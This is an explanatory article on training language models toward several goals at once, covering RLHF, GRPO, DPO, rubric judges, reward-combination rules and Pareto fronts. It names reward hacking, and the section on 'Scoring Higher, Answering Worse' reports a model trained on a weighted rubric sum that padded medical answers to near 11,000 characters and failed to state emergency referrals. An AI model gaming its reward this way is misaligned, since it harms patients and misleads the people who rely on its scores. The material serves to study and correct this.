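# Training language models toward a chosen balance of goals: reward design and multi-objective preference optimisation

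## Training a language model on more than one goal

Multi-objective preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model toward several goals at once, with a separate score for each. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In RLHF, a model produces answers, people or other models judge them, and training makes the better answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists preference training as one of three kinds of training that come after a model has learned to continue text, alongside instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Most RLHF work combines everything that makes an answer good into one number, whereas multi-objective methods keep the scores separate so that someone can decide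 how much each goal counts.

*LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for generating research ideas that are novel, feasible and effective. The paper defines novelty as originality, feasibility as practicality given current resources, and effectiveness as the likelihood that the idea achieves its intended outcome. Each of these is a facet, meaning a quality or part of an answer that has its own score. According to the paper, very novel ideas often lack feasibility, and very feasible ones leave little room for discovery. If the model offers two ideas, one more novel and the other more feasible, somebody has to decide how much feasibility a gain in novelty is worth before either idea can be called better.

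Expert reviewers weigh several goals against each other whenever they give an overall score, usually without stating the weights. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers in natural-language processing wrote 298 reviews of ideas from people and from a language model, scoring each idea on several facets and overall. The overall score correlated 0.725 with novelty, 0.642 with effectiveness and only 0.097 with feasibility. Regressing the overall score on these three facets (a calculation from the published correlations) gives standardised weights of about 0.57 for novelty, 0.43 for effectiveness and 0.03 for feasibility. Training on the overall scores alone would therefore give feasibility almost no weight, even though nobody had chosen that balance. These weights are rough because the reviewers often disagreed. When the experimenters split the reviewers in half and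 used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### How a score changes the model

Researchers call the model under training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training runs in rounds. In each round, the policy produces one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, and a scoring rule gives every answer a reward $r(x,y)$. Training also penalises departures from the initial model. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

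The reward and the penalty together form the objective that most of these methods share:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over the policy's own answers. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalised. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives the update for a single sampled answer, which raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion to $r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. An answer that has become ten times as probable as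 it was at the start therefore loses about $2.3\beta$ from its reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for answers like those it was learned from, so the policy should stay near them. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The policy that maximises the objective gives each answer its starting probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7.4. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, so the size of the rewards matters as well as their ranking.

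Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one common way to carry out the update. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and turns each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better that answer did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. GRPO then makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change an answer's probability very far in one step. The clipping rule comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs a second large network to predict expected reward; GRPO does not. The drawback, according to *OR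 Else* (2026), is that GRPO's advantage estimates depend on the size of the group, how much the rewards in it vary, and even which convention for the standard deviation the programmer picks. If all four rewards are equal, all four advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward and the sampling during training. It starts from a fixed set of answer pairs in which somebody has marked a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards. They then take the known form of the best policy and solve it for the reward, which comes out as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in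 the gap. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly have the largest effect. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. However, each pair records only which answer won. If one idea is more novel and the other more feasible, the labeller has already weighted the two goals by choosing a winner.

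### Four ways to score a facet

Every method above takes the score as given. For a facet such as novelty or feasibility, there are four common sources of scores. These sources have different requirements and produce scores that mean different things.

The classic source is a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between two answers. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between choices and scores:

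$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r(x,a)-r(x,b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two answers to the prompt $x$, $d$ is the gap between their scores, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss.

Fitting means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. To score three facets this way, a developer needs three sets of comparisons ("which idea is more novel?", "which is more feasible?") or a single set in which the labellers answered all three questions. Either option requires a lot of data. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also criticise such models for relying on surface features such as length and formatting. A gap of 1 between two scores means that people would choose the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same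 amount to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a novelty score of 2.3 means nothing by itself.

A developer can instead train a model to predict ratings, so that each answer receives a number for each attribute. Li and colleagues trained three separate models, for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, on 3,271 machine-learning papers and their conference reviews. Each model takes an idea and returns a score between 0 and 1. The difficulty is that this method needs a rating for every attribute of every training example. Reviewers had rated only novelty, and only for the 2023 papers. Li and colleagues produced the remaining ratings by prompting the language model Llama 3 to read the papers and reviews, so the feasibility and effectiveness models learned to reproduce Llama 3's ratings. Although all three models use the same scale, a 0.7 for novelty and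 a 0.7 for feasibility may not be equally hard to reach.

Since 2025 many researchers have turned to a judge with a rubric. The judge is a language model that receives a prompt, an answer and a list of criteria, and checks the answer against the list. Gunjal and colleagues define a rubric as $k$ criteria, each with a weight $w_j$ and a yes-or-no verdict $c_j$ (1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0 if it does not), and compute the reward as

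$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In their experiments, a strong language model used a reference answer as a guide to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. It sorted the criteria into essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfalls to avoid (0.9). Suppose a rubric for a research idea has three criteria: the idea differs from the nearest published method (essential), the experiment can run on public data (important), and the idea names a fallback (optional). An idea that meets all but the important criterion scores (1.0 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.65.

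Gunjal and colleagues compared this weighted sum with a looser version, in which the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, sampling 16 answers to each. The looser version did best, beating a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This result is awkward for anyone training toward a chosen balance, because the looser version doesn't show how much each criterion counted. The HealthBench figure also deserves some caution because the same model, gpt-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and evaluation. That concern mostly doesn't apply to the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond.

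The results depended a good deal on how specific the rubric was to the question and on the knowledge that went into writing it. Rubrics written for each question did better than one fixed list of generic criteria. In a separate comparison on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, and rubrics written by people led to 34.8%. Rubrics that a model wrote without the reference answer led to 32.0%, barely above the 31.7% from a judge that had no rubric but could compare each answer with the reference.

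Language models used as judges can also be biased or inaccurate. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave several models a rubric for rating the novelty of research ideas, and they avoided extreme scores and hardly ever rated an idea "not novel". The 2024 study of research ideas found that judges built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were close to chance at separating the ideas experts rated highest from those they rated lowest, with accuracies between 43.3% and 53.3%. This is poor evidence about current judges, because those models are old and the experts barely agreed among themselves. It is still a reason to compare a judge's scores with human ratings on the facet in question before training on the judge's scores.

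The simplest source of reward is a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known result, or runs code against unit tests, and returns 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes such rewards as precise but usable only where a verifiable right answer exists. A research idea has no right answer, though a program could still check that the proposal stays within a page limit or that the datasets it names exist. Even where a right answer exists, checking only the answer can miss faulty reasoning that leads to it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, covers work that uses rubrics to penalise such reasoning in mathematics.

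One idea might get +2.3 for novelty from a reward model, 0.6 for feasibility from a rating model, 7 out of 10 for effectiveness from a judge, and 1 from a length check. These four scores are on different scales, so adding them up would be meaningless. Rescaling them all to run from 0 to 1 only partly solves this, because their spreads still differ. If a judge's scores all fall between 0.5 and 0.8, the facet it scores can shift the total by at most 0.3 before weighting, while a pass-or-fail check can shift it by a full point. The chosen weights may then differ a lot from the weights that training applies. Each of the four scores can also rise without the idea improving, which researchers call reward hacking.

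### Reward vectors, weights and the Pareto front

With one score for each facet, the reward for an answer is a list of numbers called a reward vector. For the research idea it is $\big(r_{\text{nov}}, r_{\text{feas}}, r_{\text{eff}}\big)$. Multiplying each score by a weight, chosen according to how much that score should count, and adding the results gives a single number. This weighted sum is one example of scalarisation, the usual name for turning several objectives into one. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call any rule that does this a commensurating function.

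The table shows four invented ideas, with scores that already share a scale, and their totals under three sets of weights.

| Idea | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness | Total, equal weights | Total, novelty 0.6, others 0.2 | Total, feasibility 0.6, others 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.53 | **0.68** | 0.44 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.63** | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.42 | **0.70** |
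| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Each set of weights ranks a different idea first. The weights can also reverse the effect of training on an idea. If these four ideas formed a GRPO group, the average score under equal weights would be 0.58. Idea A would score below that, so the update would make ideas like A less probable. Under the novelty-heavy weights, the average would be 0.57 and A would score well above it, so the update would make ideas like A more probable, even though A's facet scores are unchanged.

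Idea B equals idea D on feasibility and effectiveness and beats it on novelty, so no set of positive weights can put D first. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on everything and strictly better on something. The Pareto front is the set of options that nothing else dominates, here A, B and C. Moving from one of these to another always lowers the score on at least one facet. The front gives no ranking of its members, and they may not have high totals. With equal weights, for example, D comes second, ahead of A and C.

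Researchers usually apply these definitions to whole policies. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) defines the front as the set of non-dominated policies, and each policy's position on it comes from its average scores over many prompts. These averages can look balanced even when none of the policy's ideas is. For example, a policy that produces ideas like A half the time and ideas like C the other half averages 0.55 on novelty, 0.60 on feasibility and 0.50 on effectiveness. A policy that always produces ideas like B would score higher on all three facets.

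### Coverage, emphasis and adjustable balance

Training a model to "balance" several goals can mean any of three things, and a method that achieves one of them can fail completely at another.

Developers may want each answer to cover all the facets evenly. This aim suits facets that are parts of a subject or points of view. For example, a reply about a disputed policy should present every reasonable position. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. They distinguish it from distributional pluralism, where a model gives each answer as often as some population would. A model that argues for one side in half its replies and for the other side in the rest could match an evenly divided population without covering both sides in any single reply. Somebody also has to list the reasonable positions, and a careless list leads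 to false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training a single small model to present several defensible perspectives by itself, where an earlier system had combined the outputs of several models. The natural measure is coverage, the share of the list that an answer addresses. Equal weights do not guarantee even coverage, because an equally weighted sum gives scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 the same total as three scores of 0.6.

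A laboratory may instead want to emphasise one facet, in which case it intends the scores to be uneven. For example, a laboratory with plenty of engineers but few original proposals might fix the weight on novelty at 0.6 and train one policy for that setting. To judge the policy, it would compare it with the starting model and measure how much novelty rose and how feasibility and effectiveness changed.

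Or they may want a model whose balance users can change after training, for instance to favour novelty when brainstorming and feasibility when writing a grant application. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable if it faithfully reflects the attributes a user specifies. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) studies models that can weight their objectives differently for different stakeholders, and starts with whether a given pair of objectives conflicts at all. If one policy can do well on both, there is little trade-off to adjust. Testing a steerable model also takes more than testing a fixed policy, because a good answer at one setting doesn't show that the setting had any effect. The benchmark in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) therefore gives every candidate response a value for every attribute, so that an evaluator can change the requested trade-off and check whether the model's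 choice of response changes accordingly.

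## Combining several scores into one reward

GRPO and PPO need one number for each answer, so a scalarisation rule must convert the reward vector into a single reward. The usual rule is a weighted sum. Its weights are easy to explain, but it can be the wrong rule for someone who wants balanced answers, no matter how the weights are set.

Suppose a model proposes three research ideas, different from those in the earlier table. Their scores for novelty and feasibility, each between 0 and 1, are (0.95, 0.15) for A, (0.55, 0.50) for B and (0.10, 0.95) for C. A is original but nearly impossible to carry out, B is middling on both, and C is easy but mostly repeats known work. None of them dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front.

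### Why no weighted sum ranks the balanced answer first

Let $w$ be the weight on novelty and $1-w$ the weight on feasibility. The totals are

$$R_A=0.15+0.80w,\qquad R_B=0.50+0.05w,\qquad R_C=0.95-0.85w$$

B beats A only if $w$ is below about 0.47 and beats C only if $w$ is above 0.50, so no weight gives B the highest score. B comes closest at $w\approx0.485$, where it scores 0.524 and A and C tie at 0.538.

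On a plot of novelty and feasibility, B lies just below the straight line from A to C. At B's novelty of 0.55, the line has a feasibility of about 0.53, while B has 0.50. A weighted sum can never rank a point below such a line first. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes weighted sums as limited to the convex regions of the Pareto front. If B had scored (0.60, 0.55), it would lie above the line and equal weights would rank it first.

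The KL penalty weakens the effect. At $w=0.485$ and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy lowers the odds of B against A by only about 13% from their starting value, so a model that already produced ideas like B would keep producing them. At $\beta=0.01$ the reduction is about 74%, and the reward doesn't push the model toward B at either value of $\beta$.

Unequal score spreads, discussed in the previous section, are also a problem for rubric criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score a judge gives to answers that satisfy it, minus the average for answers that do not. The criterion's real influence on the total is its weight times its gain. Evening out the gains made rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly on one dataset fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even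 though the gains were computed from the true labels. This happened partly because dividing by a small gain also enlarges the noise in that criterion's scores.

### Rules that favour the balanced answer

The table applies six rules to the three ideas. $s_i$ is the score on facet $i$, $n$ is the number of facets, and any weights are 0.5 each. The Chebyshev row uses the target $z=(1,1)$, and the gate requires a feasibility of at least 0.4.

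| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i w_i s_i$ | **0.550** | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Minimum | $\min_i s_i$ | 0.150 | **0.500** | 0.100 |
| Product | $\prod_i s_i$ | 0.143 | **0.275** | 0.095 |
| Harmonic mean | $n\,/\sum_i (1/s_i)$ | 0.259 | **0.524** | 0.181 |
| Chebyshev distance, made negative | $-\max_i w_i(z_i-s_i)$ | −0.425 | **−0.250** | −0.450 |
| Gate on feasibility | $\mathbf{1}[s_{\text{feas}}\ge 0.4]\,\sum_i w_i s_i$ | 0 | **0.525** | **0.525** |

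The minimum rewards improvement only on the weakest facet. Idea A would gain nothing from more novelty, while any gain in feasibility would count in full. It is the strictest of the smooth-looking rules. Because it compares the two scores directly, 0.5 for novelty must be about as good as 0.5 for feasibility. A weighted sum is less sensitive to differences between the scales, because adding the same amount to every feasibility score leaves its ranking unchanged.

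When scores are multiplied, the value of a gain on one facet is proportional to the product of the other scores. For A, which scores 0.95 on novelty and 0.15 on feasibility, a small gain in feasibility is worth about six times as much as an equal gain in novelty. A zero on any facet makes the whole reward zero. Raw scores from a reward model can be negative, and two scores of −1 multiply to +1, so they need to be transformed first. The product of scores below 1 also shrinks as facets are added, so that five scores of 0.8 give only 0.33.

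The harmonic mean avoids that shrinkage, since five scores of 0.8 still give 0.8. It also gives more weight to the weak facet. A small gain in A's feasibility raises the reward about 40 times as much as an equal gain in its novelty.

Under the Chebyshev rule, a developer sets a target for each facet, and the reward depends on the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights and a target of 1 for every facet, it ranks ideas exactly as the minimum does. Its advantage is that a developer can still put any of the three ideas first by changing the weights. C comes first when the weight on novelty is below about 0.36, B when it is between about 0.36 and 0.65, and A when it is higher.

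A gate gives no reward unless an essential criterion is met, in which case the weighted sum applies. In the table, the gate removes A but leaves B and C tied because it doesn't check novelty. With A removed, any novelty weight above 0.5 would put B first. Gates suit requirements, such as having the data the experiment needs, better than qualities where more is always better. A gate can also restrict a brevity bonus to correct answers.

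Changing the combination rule also changes how strongly the reward influences the model. B's reward exceeds A's by 0.35 under the minimum and by about 0.13 under the product. With $\beta=0.1$ in the KL-penalised objective, the first gap multiplies the odds of B over A by about 33 and the second by about 4, so $\beta$ will probably need retuning when the rule changes.

### Balance on average and balance in each answer

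Compare a policy that always gives ideas like B with one that gives ideas like A 55% of the time and ideas like C 45% of the time. The mixed policy's average scores are

$$0.55(0.95,\,0.15)+0.45(0.10,\,0.95)\approx(0.57,\,0.51)$$

It beats B's (0.55, 0.50) on both facets, although no reader receives a balanced idea. So the policy that always produces B is not on the Pareto front of policies, even though B is on the Pareto front of ideas.

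Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning separate the two aims by asking when the combining rule $u$ applies to the score vector $\mathbf{s}$:

$$\text{scalarised expected return (SER)}=u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{s}]\big),\qquad \text{expected scalarised return (ESR)}=\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{s})\big]$$

SER averages each score across answers and then combines the averages, while ESR combines the scores of each answer and then averages the results. When $u$ is the minimum, the mixed policy has an SER of 0.51, slightly above B's 0.50, but its ESR is $0.55\times0.15+0.45\times0.10\approx0.13$, far below B's 0.50. SER and ESR are always equal for a weighted sum, which therefore cannot distinguish answers that are each balanced from answers that are balanced only on average. *AETDICE* (2026) points out that the order of averaging and applying a rule matters when the rule is non-linear,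 and that a rule applied to averages typically promotes balance only on average.

The choice between SER and ESR depends on how people use the answers. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends SER when a user benefits from many runs of a policy and ESR when the user gets a single run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average patient's. A laboratory that samples 200 ideas to build a portfolio might be content with the mixture of A and C, but a student who asks for one thesis topic would not be.

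Standard language model training follows ESR because the algorithm computes a reward for each answer, then averages the rewards. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes ESR as capturing how good each realised outcome is before taking the average. Using the minimum or product of the scores as the reward in GRPO is therefore enough to train for balance within each answer. Training for balance on average takes more work because the trainer has to estimate the policy's average scores before taking their minimum or product.

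A table of results can expose the difference by giving the average of each answer's lowest score alongside the mean for each facet.

### Adding log-sigmoids to require every property at once

The product has a probabilistic version that also copes with negative scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive it for reward models fitted to pairwise choices. They begin by saying what a good answer is. For each facet they pick a reference answer to the prompt, and they call a new answer good on that facet if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Writing $\bar r_i(x)$ for the reference answer's reward, the Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability directly:

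$$p(G_i=1\mid x,y)=\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r_i(x)\big)$$

Here $G_i$ is 1 if the answer is good on facet $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the reference matters because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful.

Next comes the aim of training. Wang and colleagues want a policy that gives the answers the starting model would have given, restricted to good ones. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(G=1\mid x,y)$. They raise the second factor to the power $1/\beta$ so that the strength of the shift is adjustable. The KL-penalised objective, as the previous section explained, leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(u(x,y)/\beta)$ when the reward is $u$. The two expressions match if

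$$u(x,y)=\log p(G=1\mid x,y)$$

With several facets, the goal is an answer that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r_i(x)\big)$$

Adding the transformed rewards therefore amounts to a logical AND, whereas adding the raw rewards does not. The scores of A, B and C in the running example can be read as probabilities of being good on novelty and on feasibility. Converted back to raw Bradley–Terry rewards, they sum to 1.21 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.75 for C, so B, the balanced idea, comes last. With $\beta=1$, training on the raw sum would multiply A's odds against B by about 2.7. The transformed sum gives probabilities of being good on both facets of 0.14 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.10 for C, and training on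 it would multiply B's odds against A by about 1.9.

The transformation also limits the reward for being very good at one thing. An answer that beats the reference 99.9% of the time is hardly better than one that beats it 99% of the time, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish the two. Raw rewards would still multiply the odds of the first answer relative to the second by about ten, while the transformed rewards multiply them by 1.01.

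The independence assumption allows novelty and feasibility to conflict across ideas. It requires only that, once the prompt and the answer are fixed, a judge's novelty rating gives no information about how a judge would rate feasibility. Vague answers are a plausible exception. If half of readers take an idea to be a bold but impractical experiment and the other half take it to be a routine one, the readers who rate it higher on novelty will rate it lower on feasibility. B's probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50 are compatible with anything from a 5% to a 50% chance of being good on both, while A's range is only 10% to 15%. In the worst case, B would be less likely than A to satisfy a reader on both counts, and the formula would have ranked them in the wrong order.

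Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness, using Anthropic's preference data (about 44,000 and 42,000 examples, respectively). They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property and used PPO to train PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, at many strengths of the KL penalty. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weightings. They evaluated answers with a separate, larger reward model and counted an answer as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties.

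The transformed sum did better at every distance from the starting model. Near the starting model, where there is little room for reward hacking, the gain probably came from the AND effect. Further away, the baseline got worse with more training and the gap grew. The two rewards of a typical answer were also closer together under the transformed sum, whereas the weighted sum tended to produce answers with one high reward and one low one. This pattern is the best evidence that the rule works as derived, but it comes from only one small model and two properties, and the evaluating model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

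With this method, the designer sets the balance by choosing the reference answers instead of the weights. If the helpfulness reference is low, most answers soon exceed it, and training then concentrates on harmlessness. In the PPO experiment, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's helpfulness scores, and they say their settings are probably not the best. The method also needs the reference, since in a separate test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of zero did worse than the raw reward.

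### Easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one

Research on rubrics in 2026 has found the same weakness in the weighted sum on a larger scale. A medical rubric may have 30 criteria, one of which is whether the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a model can learn to fail that criterion and make up the points on others.

The experimenters used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric verdicts as the reward. On HealthBench, rubric coverage then rose from 26.6 to 32.1. This is the score on the benchmark's detailed criteria for each question, which is close to what training had optimised. Appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training had never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The trained model's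 answers were about four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

If two criteria have equal weights, a weighted sum gives a reminder to drink water the same credit as a correct decision about urgency, and the reminder is much easier to produce. The experimenters tested for this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, which is no larger than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

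Further training runs isolate the effect of the combining rule. All scores below are for the 4-billion-parameter model, and those for its trained versions are averages over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
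| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating of the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria in a single rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Neither tripling the weight of critical criteria nor shortening the answers helped. Changing how the verdicts were combined did help, even with the wording of every criterion unchanged. A strong KL penalty ($\beta=0.04$) also brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly by keeping the model close to where it started, and coverage was only 28.4.

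Training with the weighted sum lowered scores on a common set of appropriateness criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The experimenters have no settled explanation for the gain in writing. Much of the loss in the other domains came from a criterion on redundancy, so a reader who wants exhaustive answers might not count that part as a loss.

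### Grouping criteria that must hold together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to make related criteria stand or fall together. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For an urgent medical question these might be ruling out dangerous causes, working up the case and deciding where the patient should go. If $q_i$ is 1 when an answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is

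$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ is their total weight. Within a group this is the product rule, and across groups it is still a weighted sum.

Grouping criteria and multiplying their scores changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. Under a weighted sum, a small increase in any of these rates raises the expected reward by the same amount. Under the product, if the three outcomes are independent, the expected reward rises by $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ of the group's weight per unit increase in the hard criterion's rate, and by $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ per unit increase in the rate of either easy one.

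The full version adds a failure clause to each group. For example, a group fails if the answer delays urgent care, whatever else the answer contains. The judge reads the whole description and returns one verdict for the group. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. Across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, the grouped reward averaged 46.9 at 4 billion parameters, compared with 45.6 for the weighted sum. At 8 billion, the averages were 52.2 and 50.4.

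The repair is partial, as appropriateness stayed 17 points below that of the untrained model. The experimenters attribute the remaining gap to the weighted sum across groups, which still rewards extra material. The grouped reward also scored lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions where breadth is the goal. It compares perhaps least favorably with plain supervised training on example answers, which in medicine reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage. However, supervised training at 8 billion parameters lost 12 points on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

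### Gating on essential criteria

A gate gives a few named criteria the power to cancel the whole reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies one to questions about images. Its rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional, and every criterion has a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted sum of all the scores, multiplied by a mask $m$:

$$m=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any essential criterion scores below } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential criteria score from } 0.5 \text{ up to, but not including, } 1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

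The first mask therefore allows an answer to be only partly right on at most one essential criterion. A second mask sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition or mixing languages.

Before applying the gate, the method stretches each criterion's scores within the GRPO group so that small differences count. If every answer in a group fails an essential criterion, but some come closer than others, the stretched scores run from 0 to 0.5. The best of these answers then just meets the first condition, which keeps some learning signal where a fixed threshold would leave none.

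With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters, this reward beat one based only on checking the final answer. On three sets of training data, the averages over 15 benchmarks were 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4. The gains are consistent but modest, and they are weak evidence for the effect of gating itself because the comparison changed the rubrics, the scoring and the gate together.

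Other designs differ in how much of the reward one failure affects. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains software agents to act safely, an agent that breaks a non-negotiable rule gets a penalty score on that rule's dimension of the rubric, and its other scores don't change. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall removes the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria.

### What strict rules cost

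A strict rule often gives every answer in a group the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Suppose an answer has to meet five criteria and the policy meets each one 60% of the time, independently. About 8% of answers pass, and a group of eight has a 52% chance of containing no passing answer. In the medical experiments, when all the criteria formed a single group, 63% to 66% of the sampled groups of answers had identical rewards, and coverage ended 1.5 points lower than when the criteria were split into several groups.

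Turning graded scores into yes-or-no verdicts loses information even without a gate. In tests by Fan and colleagues, converting Mistral-7B's graded scores to verdicts cut the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 31.4%. Much of the fall comes from counting ties as errors, but ties are also useless to an algorithm that learns from which of two answers is better. Fan and colleagues propose clipping extreme scores instead, to keep any single criterion from dominating while preserving most of the grading.

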